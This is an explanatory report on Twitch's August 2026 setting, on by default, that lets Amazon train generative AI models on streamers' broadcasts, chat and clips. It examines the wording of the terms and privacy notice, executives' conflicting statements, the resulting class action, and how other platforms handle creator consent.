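# Amazon's use of Twitch content to train AI, and the streamers who object

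## Twitch, Amazon and what happened in August 2026

Amazon has owned Twitch, a livestreaming service popular mainly for video games, since 2014. On 12 August 2026, Twitch added an account setting that controls whether Amazon may use a channel's streams, recordings, clips and chat to train generative AI models, which produce new text, audio, images or video. The setting was on by default for every account, so streamers who didn't want their content used for training had to turn it off. Streamers objected the same day, and eight days later one of them sued both companies.

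### Streams, recordings, clips and chat

Twitch began in June 2011 as a spin-off of Justin.tv, a general site for live video. Most people who broadcast on it play games, though some make music, paint, or carry a camera through their day. A broadcast is called a stream, and the person making it is called a streamer. Each streamer has a channel, which is a page with its own pictures and text. Viewers type in a chat next to the video, and the streamer answers aloud. When the stream ends, Twitch can keep the recording as a video on demand, or VOD. A clip is a short excerpt from a stream, often made by a viewer.

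All of this passes through Twitch's servers. The streamer's software compresses the picture and sound and sends them to Twitch, which converts the video into versions for faster and slower connections and sends it to the audience. Every chat message also reaches a Twitch server before anyone else sees it, according to engineering documents described in PPC Land's *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training* (2026). Twitch, an Amazon subsidiary, therefore already has material that an outside AI developer would have to scrape, that is, download in bulk with automated tools.

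A channel also contains other people's words. Viewers write the chat, sometimes thousands of words in an evening, and guests may speak on the stream. The channel owner's setting therefore also decides whether Amazon can train AI on what viewers and guests say, though they never see that setting.

### How streamers earn money

Viewers can subscribe to a channel for a monthly fee, part of which goes to the streamer. Subscribers get extras such as custom emotes (small pictures to use in chat) and a badge next to their name. Viewers can also buy subscriptions for each other. A subscription lapses after a month unless someone renews it, so a streamer who stops broadcasting soon stops earning. Streamers also earn money from advertising and from tips, which viewers send through Twitch or an outside payment service. Larger channels have sponsors as well.

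Streamers' incomes vary enormously. Kai Cenat holds the record for the most-subscribed channel, with 1,112,947 subscribers. Warren Pandiscia, the streamer who sued, has a little over 900 followers after about ten years and more than 1,000 hours of streaming, and following a channel is free. For those who do make a living from streaming, a change in Twitch's rules changes their working conditions. In 2022, Twitch cut some payouts, and its executives then spent the annual TwitchCon convention trying to win back trust. Mary Kish, then Twitch's director of community, told Fortune (2022) that streamers "pay for their houses and feed their children with this money". Four years later, Kish was one of the two people who had to defend the AI setting.

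### Amazon's purchase and Twitch's size

Amazon bought Twitch in 2014 for about $970 million in cash. Twitch then had more than 55 million monthly visitors, who watched over 250 million hours a month from more than a million broadcasters. Hexeum's *Twitch in May 2026* (2026) reported 1.56 billion hours watched that month, roughly six times as many, with an average of 2.1 million people watching at any moment. The number of active streamers has fallen recently, and Hexeum put it at its lowest since 2020.

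It is less certain how many streamers that leaves. According to the legal complaint against Twitch, as summarised by PPC Land, between 3.2 and 6.9 million people go live each month, and the site has more than 240 million monthly users. The plaintiff hopes to represent all of these streamers, and so has no reason to choose small numbers. Even at the low end, the setting reached millions of accounts.

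Twitch has a large audience, but Fortune (2026) reported in June that the service had struggled to turn its hours of broadcasts into profit. Zach Bussey, a streamer who writes a newsletter about the industry, says Twitch has never made a profit. Dan Clancy, then Twitch's chief executive, told Fortune that the service would probably not have grown so big without Amazon, and that Amazon may not have fully understood what it was buying.

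Amazon has since integrated Twitch more closely with the rest of the company. PPC Land noted that advertisers buy space on Twitch through Amazon's ad-buying system, which is part of an advertising business with revenue of $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon can therefore cover Twitch's losses, and it also builds AI models and needs material to train them on.

### What training means

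A generative model is a very large set of numbers and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the numbers. Software gives the model an example with something missing, the model fills the gap, and the software measures how far the answer is from the original. The software then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this process an enormous number of times.

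The missing part depends on the kind of model. For text, it is usually the next word, and a line of Twitch chat works as well as a line from a novel. For video, engineers commonly cover the frames with random noise and train the model to recover them. A model that does this well can turn pure noise and a written description into a scene that nobody filmed. PPC Land reported a more modest example from Twitch, in which a streamer's voice could help refine a speech-to-text model and so improve captions on Twitch and elsewhere at Amazon.

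After training, nobody can delete a stream from the model, because the stream's effect is spread in tiny amounts across numbers that many other examples also changed. A streamer who deletes a VOD may keep it out of later training, but that doesn't change a finished model. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, which is very expensive. The Twitch setting also blocks only future training, as eWeek's *Twitch AI Training Is On by Default* (2026) pointed out, so it doesn't affect a model that Amazon finished last year.

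Running a model on a stream is different from training one on it. AutoMod, Twitch's automated moderation tool, checks chat messages as they arrive. According to Engadget's *Twitch streamers can now refuse to let Amazon train its genAI models*, Twitch says AutoMod does not retain users' data or generate anything from it. The tool still works however a streamer sets the new switch.

### Opt-in and opt-out

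Under an opt-in rule, a company uses nothing until a person agrees, while under an opt-out rule it uses everything until a person refuses. The result differs only for people who do nothing, whether they never heard of the choice, meant to make it later, or don't care.

YouTube lets creators opt in to having AI companies other than its owner, Google, train on their videos. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* explains that the setting is off unless a creator turns it on and picks the companies, so a creator who ignores it shares nothing through it. Amazon, by contrast, treats streamers who ignore Twitch's setting as having allowed the training. 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* raised the concern on the first day that some streamers would miss the announcement or never follow the steps to opt out. Twitch has millions of streamers, many of whom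 broadcast only now and then, so these streamers could well be the majority.

### Chronology

- 2024: At an event that the news site The Information held, Mike Minton, then Twitch's chief monetization officer, faced the question whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI models. "Yeah, for sure," he said, in a reply that TechSpot (2026) dug out two years later.
- December 2024: Amazon launched Nova Reel, a model that makes video from a written description or a picture, and began selling it through its cloud service Bedrock.
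- July 2025: Minton became chief product officer, as GamesBeat's *Twitch's CPO chimes in on clipping, gaming culture* (2026) recounts. He held that post when the AI setting appeared.
- 3 April 2026: A group of YouTube creators sued Amazon in Seattle, alleging that it had scraped millions of their videos to train its video model, Berg (2026), in *YouTube Creators Say Amazon Scrapes Videos To Train AI*, reported.
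- May 2026: A request appeared on UserVoice, the public forum where Twitch users post proposals and vote on them. It asked Twitch to make AI training optional and to leave everyone out by default.
- June 2026: Clancy told Fortune that the scraping of Twitch by AI labs had not been a major threat.
- July 2026: Bussey drew attention to the training programme, according to Hitmarker's *Twitch is using streamer content to train Amazon's AI models by default*. Rumours spread in the week before Twitch confirmed it.
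- 12 August 2026: Twitch's support account announced the setting, "Training for Generative AI", in a post on X. Twitch published no formal blog post, and the later complaint says that it sent no email either.
- 12 August 2026: Twitch also amended its terms of service and its privacy notice.
- 12 August 2026: Minton and Kish took questions for about an hour on Twitch's Patch Notes stream. Minton explained the default by saying that otherwise "nobody would opt in", as Aftermath's *Twitch Says Quiet Part Out Loud* recorded.
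- 12 August 2026: Within hours of the announcement, a forum request for an opt-in rule stood at nearly 14,000 votes, by the count in Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams*.
- 13 August 2026: The technology site Tom's Guide ran an interview with Bussey, *'This feels much more like Amazon forcing the issue on them'*. Bussey seems to have given it the evening before, since he spoke of the Patch Notes stream as "an hour ago".
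- 20 August 2026: Pandiscia filed a proposed class action against Twitch and Amazon in the federal court for Northern California. In a suit of this kind one person asks to represent everyone in the same position.
- 17 September 2026: Clancy gave a keynote at the Tokyo Game Show that dealt partly with the value of live streaming in an age of AI, as the Japanese site ケータイ Watch's *Twitch CEOがTGSで語る、AI時代に求められる「本物の繋がり」とライブコミュニティの価値* (2026) reported.
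- 2 December 2026: Clancy announced that he was leaving. He gave as his reasons a wish for time to spend on other causes and on streaming himself, according to Dina (2026), in *Twitch CEO Dan Clancy leaves, 'incredibly bullish about the future'*.
- 3 December 2026: Twitch had a successor a day after Clancy's announcement, Bussey (2026), in *Dan Clancy Steps Down, New Twitch CEO, Wrapped/Recap Season*, noted.

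### What is in dispute

News outlets reported the same announcement differently. Aftermath wrote that Amazon planned to scrape Twitch for training data, while TechSpot and Tom's Guide wrote that it had been using streamers' content for years. Wilde (2026) wrote more carefully, in *Amazon's Twitch is using livestreams to train its generative AI*, that Amazon had indicated that week, for the first time, that it could use any broadcast on Twitch.

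Part of the confusion comes from treating what Amazon may use and what it has used as one matter. Anyone can read the setting, the terms and the privacy notice to find out what Amazon may use, but these don't show what it has used or since when. Minton's answer from 2024 is good evidence that some work was under way by then, since he was a senior executive replying to a direct question. But according to the complaint, he described it as prototyping, not production-scale work, and in August 2026 he said that he did not know what Amazon had used. "For years" may turn out to be right, but his two answers don't show which models it would be true of, or how much Twitch content went into them.

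The streamers' anger is much easier to document, but they object for different reasons. Those who mind that Twitch never asked might accept an opt-in rule, and those who mind working for nothing might want a fee. Streamers who want no generative models made from their work would accept neither. The people who fill an angry chat or vote on a forum are also self-selected, and 14,000 votes is a small number compared with the millions who go live each month, most of whom have said nothing in public either way.

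The popularity of the policy does not determine whether Amazon was legally entitled to use the material. Every streamer grants Twitch a licence to use their content in certain ways, and Twitch changed the wording of that licence on the day it announced the setting. A court might decide that the old wording already covered AI training, in which case Twitch did not have to offer an opt-out. If the old wording did not cover it, the court would have to decide whether streamers consent to training by leaving the setting unchanged.

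## What Twitch's setting, terms and privacy notice say

Twitch's rules on AI training appear in three documents. A help article describes the new setting and answers common questions about it. The Terms of Service contain the licence every streamer grants Twitch, and the Privacy Notice lists what Twitch does with people's information. Twitch amended the Terms and the Privacy Notice on 12 August 2026, the day the setting appeared.

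LiveReacting's *Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026) reproduces much of the help article. LiveReacting sells streaming software and wrote the page partly to attract customers, but other outlets quote several of the same sentences with matching wording. LiveReacting also compared the old and new versions of the Terms and the Privacy Notice, which Twitch keeps in public archives.

### Where the switch is

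To find the AI switch on the web, a streamer clicks their avatar, opens Settings and then Security and Privacy, and scrolls to the Privacy section at the bottom. In the mobile app, the same page is under Profile and then Settings. Turning the switch off in one place also turns it off in the other, according to Engadget. The page also has security options such as two-factor authentication. Streamers adjust chat moderation in the Creator Dashboard, so someone who runs a channel every night may rarely open the Security and Privacy page.

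Twitch labels the switch "Allow your channel content to train generative AI content models at Amazon." It then warns that turning the switch off does not stop Twitch and Amazon from using channel content for the other purposes in the Privacy Notice.

Each account has its own switch, so a person with two accounts has to turn off both. The switch applies to everything streamed to the channel, whatever software the streamer uses. When a streamer broadcasts to Twitch and YouTube at the same time, the switch applies only to the Twitch copy.

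Judging by its published wording, Twitch turned the setting on for teenagers too. The Terms allow users from age 13, or 16 in Australia, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' legal documents. The passages LiveReacting quotes from the help article make no exception for younger users' accounts.

### What the switch covers

Twitch says in the FAQ attached to the help article that, while the switch is on, Amazon may use the stream and its chat, VODs, clips, highlights (excerpts that a streamer saves from a past broadcast), and any text or images on the channel page. The list does not include private messages, viewing history or account details. Those are not channel content in the ordinary sense, so the switch does not appear to affect them.

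Twitch promises people who opt out that their content "will not be used in future training of a model developed by Amazon" if the model's purpose is to generate text, audio, images or video. The promise doesn't cover a system that ranks channels for a viewer, so Amazon could still train one on an opted-out stream. It also doesn't cover a generative model developed by another company, though Twitch has not said that it passes streams to other developers.

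The setting covers speech recognition as well as chatbots and video generators. Twitch's own example of what it allows is using a streamer's audio to refine speech-to-text models. Captioning tools count as generative AI because they produce text, though many people would not think of them that way. A streamer who opts out keeps captions on the stream, because Twitch still runs the captioning model on it, but Amazon may no longer use the stream to improve that model.

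### What continues when the switch is off

Twitch names four kinds of AI use that continue for everyone, including streamers who have opted out: AutoMod, automatic captions, recommendations to viewers, and tools that help with sponsorship campaigns during a stream. Twitch also still transcribes the speech of streamers who have opted out. Engadget reported that Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, said on the Patch Notes stream that "nearly every bit of audio is transcribed into text across the entire site" and that Twitch uses the text for stream summaries and moderation.

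The main reason Twitch gives is safety. In *Twitch Adds AI Training Opt-Out Setting for Streamers*, DeFelice quoted the FAQ's argument that turning these protections off for one person would weaken them for everyone else. That is convincing for moderation, since a filter that skipped some people's messages would protect nobody from those people. It is much less convincing for sponsorship tools, since a streamer who went without them would mainly affect their own channel.

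Twitch also argues more generally that some of its AI "runs the service itself", as its servers and code do. This argument fits recommendations better, because Twitch has to order its channels somehow, and a streamer who asked to stay out of that process would be hard to place on the site. But it only explains why Twitch has to run a model on a stream, not why Twitch or Amazon would need to keep the stream afterwards to train the next version.

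Twitch's assurances about data use cover only some of its tools. Twitch writes that AutoMod "does not retain your data and use it to produce content", and it gives a similar assurance for captions. LiveReacting found no such statement about recommendations or sponsorship tools. The AutoMod sentence is also ambiguous. Engadget took it to mean that AutoMod does not retain data at all, but it could also mean that AutoMod keeps data but doesn't use it to produce content. The second reading would still allow Twitch to train better moderation filters on old chat, which many streamers might accept if Twitch explained it.

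According to DeFelice's summary of the FAQ, streamers control whether AI helps them make content or grow their channel. But the label beside the switch lists tools for growth among the things that turning it off won't affect. Some of these tools probably have separate controls. If so, a streamer who wants as little AI as possible has to look for each control separately.

### "Future training"

The promise to people who opt out covers only "future training". According to LiveReacting, Twitch publishes no process for withdrawing material from earlier training and does not say whether any such training took place. Retraining is expensive, so the lack of a process is not surprising, but Twitch could still have told streamers whether their recordings had been used to train a model.

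The word "future" is clear enough in the extreme cases. Models that are already finished stay as they are. A VOD from 2023 that is still on the channel should be kept out of a model that Amazon starts training next year, because the promise depends on when the training happens, not when the video was recorded.

The wording is less clear for cases in between. Suppose that Amazon copied a recording into a collection of training material in July, the streamer opted out in August, and training began in November. The promise should apply because training began after the streamer opted out, but Amazon would have to find the recording and remove it from the collection. The passages that LiveReacting quotes do not specify how Amazon does this, how quickly a change in the setting takes effect, or what happens to a training run already under way, which can last for weeks.

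### Reports that the switch turned itself back on

*Twitch Sparks Backlash For Enrolling Streamers In Amazon AI Training* (Velasco, 2026) says many users reported turning the setting off and later finding it on again. This happened even on the desktop site, where some had found that the change lasted better than in the app, according to the reports. The complaint against Twitch repeats these reports but does not resolve them, as PPC Land noted.

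Neither account gives a number of users or a cause. The switch may have failed to save the change, the page may have shown the wrong position while Twitch's servers held the right one, or something may have turned the setting back on after the servers had saved it. A display error would affect nobody's content, but a change that never saved would leave a streamer opted in when they believed they had opted out. There is no good evidence that Twitch caused the problem deliberately, and a rushed launch could produce any of these faults.

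Velasco advised turning the switch off, waiting a few seconds and refreshing the page to see whether the change had held. Since the app and the website share one setting, a streamer can also change it on a computer and check it on a phone. Checking again a few days later would show whether the switch had reverted.

### Ana and Ben

Twitch applies the setting to channels, which leads to some odd results when people take part in each other's streams. Suppose one streamer, Ana, has turned the setting off, and another, Ben, has left it on.

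Amazon may not train future generative models on Ana's own broadcast, its VOD, its chat or the clips viewers make from it. AutoMod still checks the chat, and Twitch still transcribes what Ana says.

Ben then types a joke in Ana's chat. Twitch says that for chat on another person's stream, "their opt-out preferences govern if that chat can be used for training". Ana has opted out, so Amazon may not train on Ben's joke, even though Ben has left his setting on.

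Later that evening Ana types a message in Ben's chat, where Ben's setting applies, so Amazon may train on her message. She cannot change that from her own account, and she cannot see how Ben has set his switch. She can ask him to turn it off, or she can stop writing there. People who watch Twitch but never stream are always in this position, because their own switch covers only their unused channel and everything they write goes into channels that other people control.

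In the fourth case, Ben invites Ana onto his stream, and she talks on camera for an hour. This case is harder because the rule about other people's streams mentions only chat, and the FAQ passages that LiveReacting and DeFelice quote do not mention guests. On the Patch Notes stream, Minton answered a question about guests, but that spoken answer is not part of Twitch's written rules.

Under the written rules, Ben's setting seems to apply. The broadcast is on his channel, and Twitch lists "your stream" as eligible material without excluding the parts where someone else is speaking. Ana's opt-out covers only content on her own channel. If this reading is right, Amazon may train on her face and voice in Ben's broadcast. If she also broadcasts the conversation on her channel, Amazon has promised not to train on that recording, but it may still use Ben's.

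Ana has an account, so she has at least accepted Twitch's Terms. Ben's flatmate, who walks through the room and says hello, may never have seen them.

### The texts before and after 12 August

The table sets out the wording that matters most for AI training.

| Document and subject | Until 11 August 2026 | From 12 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms: purpose of the licence | "in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services" | "in connection with Twitch and/or its affiliates' business" |
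| Terms: storing content | No comparable passage | Anyone who streams is "directing Twitch" to keep copies of the content and of each piece of it |
| Terms: AI | No mention | No mention |
| Privacy Notice: uses of information | A list of uses, mostly to do with running and improving Twitch, without AI | The same list, plus improving technology, including AI, and developing or deploying "our generative AI models and services" |
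| Privacy Notice: information collected earlier | A promise not to weaken its protection without consent | The same promise |

### The licence in the Terms

Streamers keep their copyright in what they stream, upload or post, which the Terms call "User Content", but they give Twitch a very broad licence to it. In the version that ConductAtlas captured on 11 September, Twitch and its sub-licensees (companies to which it passes on its rights) may copy, adapt, publish and make derivative works from User Content anywhere in the world without paying. WpStream's *Twitch's terms of service never mention AI. Read them anyway*, a blog post from a company that sells video hosting, had already quoted much the same language in early August, when the AI programme was still a rumour. The post also pointed out that the licence covers the name, likeness and voice that a user submits with the content.

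Twitch changed the sentence in its Terms about purpose. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, the Terms said from 27 October 2023 to 11 August 2026 that Twitch could exercise its rights in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services. ConductAtlas' *Twitch may monetize User Content license* (2026) contains the same sentence from a copy made in April, four months before the dispute began, so the evidence for the old wording does not depend on the people suing Twitch. The new sentence refers to the business of Twitch "and/or its affiliates", which include its parent company, Amazon.

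This change widens the licence's stated purpose. If Amazon trained a video generator on Twitch streams and sold it to advertising agencies, that would be hard to describe as monetizing Twitch, but it would plainly be part of Amazon's business. After 12 August, the stated purpose clearly covers it.

The change does not show that Twitch was thinking about AI. LiveReacting found no mention of AI, machine learning or model training in the new Terms, and Twitch has not connected the edit with the setting. Amazon has other uses for Twitch's content, such as selling Twitch's advertising through its own ad system, and a lawyer tidying up the Terms might well want the licence to cover that. LiveReacting concluded that the Terms don't support the claim that Twitch rewrote them to take people's streams. That is a fair reading of the text, but the shared date makes a connection more plausible than LiveReacting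 allows.

It is also unclear whether the old wording ruled out AI training. It described what Twitch "can" do, without the word "only", so it could be read as either a limit on the licence or an example of what the licence permits. WpStream argued that Twitch never needed an AI clause because the right to make derivative works already covered a model trained on a VOD. It also relied on a phrase about media channels "now known or later developed". But that phrase most naturally refers to the places where content may appear, and WpStream's post did not discuss the sentence about monetizing Twitch. Warren Pandiscia's lawyers read the edit as a sign that the old licence did not cover training.

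The passage on storage is known mainly from the complaint. The Next Web's *Twitch and Amazon face a class action over livestream AI training* (2026) reported that, under this passage, anyone who streams is directing Twitch to store their User Content and every individual piece of it. According to PPC Land, those pieces include each video clip, audio segment, image and text element, and the user also directs Twitch to run any automated tools enabled on the account, which may generate and store more content.

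The passage gives Twitch a written basis for keeping a stream in small pieces, but it doesn't mention training or show that Amazon has received any of the pieces. It understandably alarmed people, because an engineer would cut streams into labelled pieces to prepare them for training. Labelled pieces would also suit a tool that makes clips automatically. The word "directing" has a more ordinary explanation too, since US copyright law protects hosting companies from some claims over material they store "at the direction of a user".

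### Deleting a stream

According to the complaint, as The Next Web quoted it, the Terms also say that the licence ends "once you delete such User Content from the Twitch Services", or generally when the user closes the account. The exceptions do not include AI training. This clause is in tension with the main grant, which describes Twitch's rights as irrevocable and as lasting forever where the law allows. The usual way to reconcile two such clauses is to treat the specific one as an exception to the general one.

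PPC Land describes the clause as applying to live and pre-recorded audiovisual works, so it clearly covers VODs and clips. Chat messages and channel page text are not audiovisual works, and the licence for them may continue after their author deletes them.

A streamer who wants to keep old recordings away from Amazon can change the setting or delete the recordings. The setting leaves the VOD online, so the streamer has to rely on a promise about future training. Deleting the VOD appears, under the clause, to end Twitch's right to use it for anything outside the exceptions, but the streamer's audience loses the recording too. Twitch lets streamers download their VODs first to keep a private copy.

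### The Privacy Notice

The change to the Privacy Notice is the best documented. *Privacyverklaring Twitch.tv (Privacy Notice)* (2026), from a site that tracks such documents, compares copies from 11 and 13 August. The only differences are the new passage on AI and the removal of a stray space. ConductAtlas' *Twitch Privacy Notice* (2026) recorded the same addition. Its copy dates from 00:23 UTC on 13 August, when it was still 12 August in the United States, which is why some records give the later date.

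In the January 2026 version, Twitch said it used information to run and develop the features and services "found on the Twitch Services". It also listed security, payments, recommendations, advertising, fraud prevention and the study of usage trends. In August it added that it uses information "to test and improve technology, including machine learning and artificial intelligence", for the benefit of customers "across our products and services". It said this includes developing or deploying generative AI models.

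Twitch changed its privacy notice in the same direction as the Terms. The old list could probably have covered an AI tool that Twitch built for its own site, since that would be a new feature of the service, but a general Amazon model is much harder to fit into it. The new passage has no such limit, although its wording is vaguer than the label beside the switch, because "our" models could mean Twitch's or Amazon's. Twitch refers readers to an Amazon page, the Generative AI Development Disclosure, which suggests that it means both.

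According to LiveReacting, that page describes Amazon's training data in general terms, without naming Twitch or offering an opt-out. Pandiscia's lawyers tried the link on 20 August and reached an error page.

The new passage is also broader than the setting, which concerns only channel content. The notice concerns every kind of personal information that Twitch collects, which may include viewing habits and messages to customer support. Twitch does not say which of these it uses for AI, and the notice does not mention an opt-out. The notice is broad enough for Twitch to let Amazon train a model on what people watch, even people who have never streamed, and the switch, as Twitch describes it, would not prevent this. There is no evidence that Amazon has done so. "Deploy" also covers running an existing model, so Twitch would have had some reason to add the sentence even if it trained nothing.

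The date of the amendment does not show when the training began, and Minton's 2024 answer suggests that at least some experiments came before the amendment.

### The promise about information collected earlier

In both versions of the notice, Twitch promises that later policies will not weaken the protection of information it already holds unless the people affected consent, as The Next Web reported. This matters a great deal for old streams. PPC Land's summary includes the word "materially", so a trivial change would not need consent.

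The new passage does not distinguish between information from before and after 12 August. Twitch says only that it uses "such information" to develop AI. The two parts of the notice therefore conflict for a stream from 2022, unless AI training leaves people no less protected than before or the streamers have consented to it. It is hard to argue that people are no less protected, because a person cannot remove a recording from a finished model. Whether streamers consent by leaving a setting unchanged is a question for the court.

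The promise protects only personal information. Ana's face, voice and username are clearly personal, but an hour of game footage in which nobody speaks may not be, even if Ana made it.

In both versions, Twitch also promises to give people notice and a chance to decline before it shares their personal information with third parties. The value of this promise to streamers depends on whether Amazon, which owns Twitch, counts as a third party. Amazon is legally a separate company, though people wouldn't ordinarily call a parent company an outsider.

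### Other ways to object

*Your Privacy Controls & Choices*, a Twitch page that does not list the AI setting, tells users they can also write to Twitch's support team under "Privacy Questions" to ask it to restrict how it processes particular information, or to object to the processing altogether. Twitch may ask for a date of birth or an IP address to confirm who is writing. Ana could try making such a request about the messages she left in Ben's chat. Twitch doesn't say on the page how it decides these requests, and it promises no particular result.

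Twitch warns on the same page that it may keep some information even after a user closes their account, for the activities described in its Privacy Notice. Since 12 August, those activities have included developing generative AI.

### Later changes and differences between countries

LiveReacting rechecked its quotations against the live help article on 7 September and found them unchanged. The Privacy Notice seems to have stayed the same from August until at least mid-November, when ConductAtlas' *Disclosure to comply with legal requests* (2026) still showed the August amendment as the latest.

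The record for the Terms is weaker. ConductAtlas captured them on 21 October and found nothing newer than its September version. But it also reported no change since it began monitoring the document, even though its own April copy contains the sentence that Twitch replaced in August. It missed that edit, so it could have missed another.

Twitch documents no exception for any country. LiveReacting found the new AI passage in the British, German and French editions of the Privacy Notice, all dated 12 August, and the same setting in the British help article. It added that shared wording doesn't prove the default is the same everywhere. Twitch's general policy is to offer the same privacy options regardless of location, with additional rights for residents of the European Economic Area, Brazil, California and some other US states. A streamer in Berlin may therefore have stronger grounds to object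 than one in Texas, but both can check the switch on their settings page.

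## What Twitch's executives said, and how other platforms compare

Twitch's documents cover what Amazon may do with a channel's content, but not what Amazon has already done or why Twitch turned the setting on for everyone. The fullest answers come from Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, and Mary Kish, its head of community, who took questions from an angry chat for about an hour on 12 August 2026. Minton had answered one of those questions two years earlier.

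### Minton's answer in 2024

In spring 2024, at The Information's summit on the creator economy, someone asked Minton whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI models. He answered, "Yeah, for sure." According to TechSpot (2026), he added that this happened within the bounds of user trust and privacy regulations, and that "of course we have a role to play in that".

The Information summarised the answer more cautiously in its own report, which is dated 2 April 2024 and was written during the summit. It wrote that Amazon "is testing" the use of Twitch content to train its models, which fits "prototyping", the complaint's word for what he described.

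Both words describe an experiment. Engineers might train a small model on a sample of streams, or adjust an existing one with them, to find out whether the material is useful. Such a test can involve a lot of recordings and can lead to a product, but Minton's answer doesn't show that this one did either.

### What they said on 12 August

Viewers of the Patch Notes stream wanted to know whether Amazon had already used their content. "I don't actually know the answer to that question," Minton said. According to Aftermath, he also said that "Twitch has not been training models" and that he could not speak to what Amazon was or was not training. He guessed at what Amazon would use from now on, saying, "I would assume anything that's part of your channel content," although he was there to explain the policy and Twitch's own FAQ listed what it covered.

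Kish sounded more certain. "We do know that it's being used to train models," she said. She added that the possible uses were broad and that listing 500 of them would not help anyone.

Twitch also replied to critics in writing. According to Hitmarker, a Twitch account posted that "Twitch is not training GenAI models on streamer content."

Minton tried to distinguish Amazon's training from the AI that viewers already see on the site. He said that captions, automatic clips and stream summaries run on existing models, not on whatever Amazon is developing. Net Influencer's *Twitch Confirms Amazon Trains AI on Streamers, Triggering Creator Backlash* also quotes him as saying that Twitch does not currently use generative AI features on the platform. That is hard to reconcile with the summaries, since a model that summarises a stream is generating text. It also conflicts with Twitch's FAQ, which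 gives speech-to-text as an example of a generative model. Minton may have meant something narrower, such as chatbots and video generators.

### Which answers fit together

Some of the statements that seem to contradict each other are compatible, because some are about Twitch and others are about Amazon. The FAQ concerns models that Amazon develops, while the post from the Twitch account says only that Twitch isn't training any. Both could be true, although Hitmarker wrote that the FAQ directly contradicts the post. The post could still mislead someone who wanted to know whether anybody was training on their streams. Minton's statement that Twitch has not been training models is also compatible with his 2024 answer, which was about Amazon.

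Kish's statement is harder to reconcile with Minton's. If Kish knew when she spoke that Amazon was training on Twitch content, the answer to the viewers' question was yes, and Minton should have been able to give it. He may not have known which models and streams were involved, but the viewers had not asked for those details. Alternatively, Kish may have been describing the purpose of the setting, as her next words about possible uses suggest. In that case the two statements don't conflict, but hers is not evidence that training had begun.

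Minton's two answers are only partly consistent. He may not have known whether the 2024 tests led to a finished model, especially after he changed jobs. But he told an audience in 2024 that Amazon was using Twitch content, and he does not seem to have mentioned this when streamers asked him two years later.

He said that he and Kish were trying to "triangulate" their answers because "What we say can get us in trouble", in different ways around the world, and that he was not speaking for Amazon. This may explain his reply, since an executive worried about legal trouble might say "I don't know" when he means that he can't confirm something. His reply therefore doesn't suggest that the tests stopped, and it isn't an admission that they continued.

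Minton runs Twitch's own products, so he is a good source on them. He has said that he lacks knowledge of Amazon's models, so he can neither confirm nor rule out that they contain Twitch content. The same limit applies to his reassurances about what will happen to the content in future.

### "For years"

TechSpot and Tom's Guide reported that Amazon had been training on Twitch content for years. The Next Web's *Twitch will train Amazon’s AI on your streams* (2026) also reported this, giving the period as "a couple of years" without naming a source. Net Influencer argued that Twitch's announcement effectively confirmed training that was already under way.

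The announcement doesn't make clear whether Amazon already trains AI on Twitch content or plans to. Twitch wrote that the setting lets people opt out of having their content "used to train generative AI content models across Amazon", which could mean either. The FAQ refers to future use, stating that content "may be used for future Gen AI model improvements".

Some evidence also suggests that the main programme was new. On 31 July 2026, Bussey posted that Twitch and Amazon were "apparently planning to use streams to train Generative AI". According to WpStream, which quoted the post, he said that multiple sources expected an announcement in the coming months. His sources described something that had not yet started, though they may not have known about earlier tests.

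Minton described tests in April 2024, Bussey's unnamed sources described a plan in July 2026, and Kish may have described current training in August 2026. Nobody has confirmed what Amazon did in the 28 months between Minton's two appearances. Amazon could well have continued, since it was building a video model for part of that time and its subsidiary Twitch had a large supply of video. But that is an inference, and the outlets that wrote "for years" presented it as something Twitch had confirmed.

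TechSpot also wrote that users had been automatically opted in for years, but the setting didn't exist before August. If Amazon used the streams before then, it did so without offering streamers any choice, which is a more serious complaint than being opted in by default.

### Amazon and Twitch's chief executive

Amazon could answer most of these questions, but it left Twitch to explain. Aftermath, Engadget and TechSpot quoted nobody speaking for Amazon in their reports on the stream, and the company's published descriptions of its training data are too general to help.

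Bussey told Tom's Guide that the decision was probably never Twitch's to make. He thinks Twitch depends on Amazon's money and may at most have negotiated the opt-out. This was his impression from how Minton talked, and it fits Minton's remark that he is not responsible for Amazon's training efforts. It also fits Bussey's July post, which said that creators might be able to opt out of some of the training. Twitch or Amazon had apparently been considering an opt-out before the August backlash.

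Kish credited streamers for the switch, calling it "a reflection of reacting to this community's voice", according to TechSpot. But the UserVoice request from May had asked for the opposite default.

Dan Clancy, who was still Twitch's chief executive in August 2026, seems to have made no public statement about the setting when it appeared. His closest comments came two months earlier, at a Fortune conference in Aspen. In *Twitch CEO*, Herrera (2026) reported that Clancy did not expect AI avatars to replace human streamers and thought AI tools would help people "access their creativity". Clancy said that "AI is trying to take humans out of the equation", while live video keeps them at the centre. The report includes no comment from him on Amazon training its own models on streamers' content.

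### "Nobody would opt in"

Minton explained the default by saying, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in," and called this the honest answer. People in chat replied in capitals that Twitch shouldn't have launched it in that case, and that if no one would opt in, no one wanted it.

The prediction is wrong if taken literally, because Minton also said that he would probably leave the setting on if he were a streamer. He presumably meant that very few people would agree, which could be because streamers considered the request and refused, or because most of them never opened the settings page. In the first case, Amazon gets content by default from people who don't want it used. In the second, Amazon can't infer what streamers want from their silence. Either way, Minton has explained why an opt-out rule is better for Amazon, but he hasn't given streamers a reason to accept one.

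There is some evidence that people do opt in, and in large enough numbers to improve a product. Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another, began a programme in 2023 that let developers share their code for AI training. Roblox's *Review Your Generative AI Data Sharing Preferences* (2024) thanked those who had taken part and said that their code had made the company's programming assistant more effective. Roblox did not say how many people had volunteered, and code is less personal than a face or a voice. A year later, it replaced the programme with one that was on by default for new work, perhaps because volunteers had not supplied enough code.

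Minton's answer also assumes that Amazon would offer nothing in return. Velasco argued that perks or payment could have persuaded people to opt in. Bussey said platforms that ask to train on creators' work should at least offer to pay them. Roblox developers had made similar suggestions in the comments under the 2024 announcement, and one proposed that the company take a smaller cut of sales from those who share. Surveys and experiments are better evidence than Minton's guess of how many people would agree, and on what terms.

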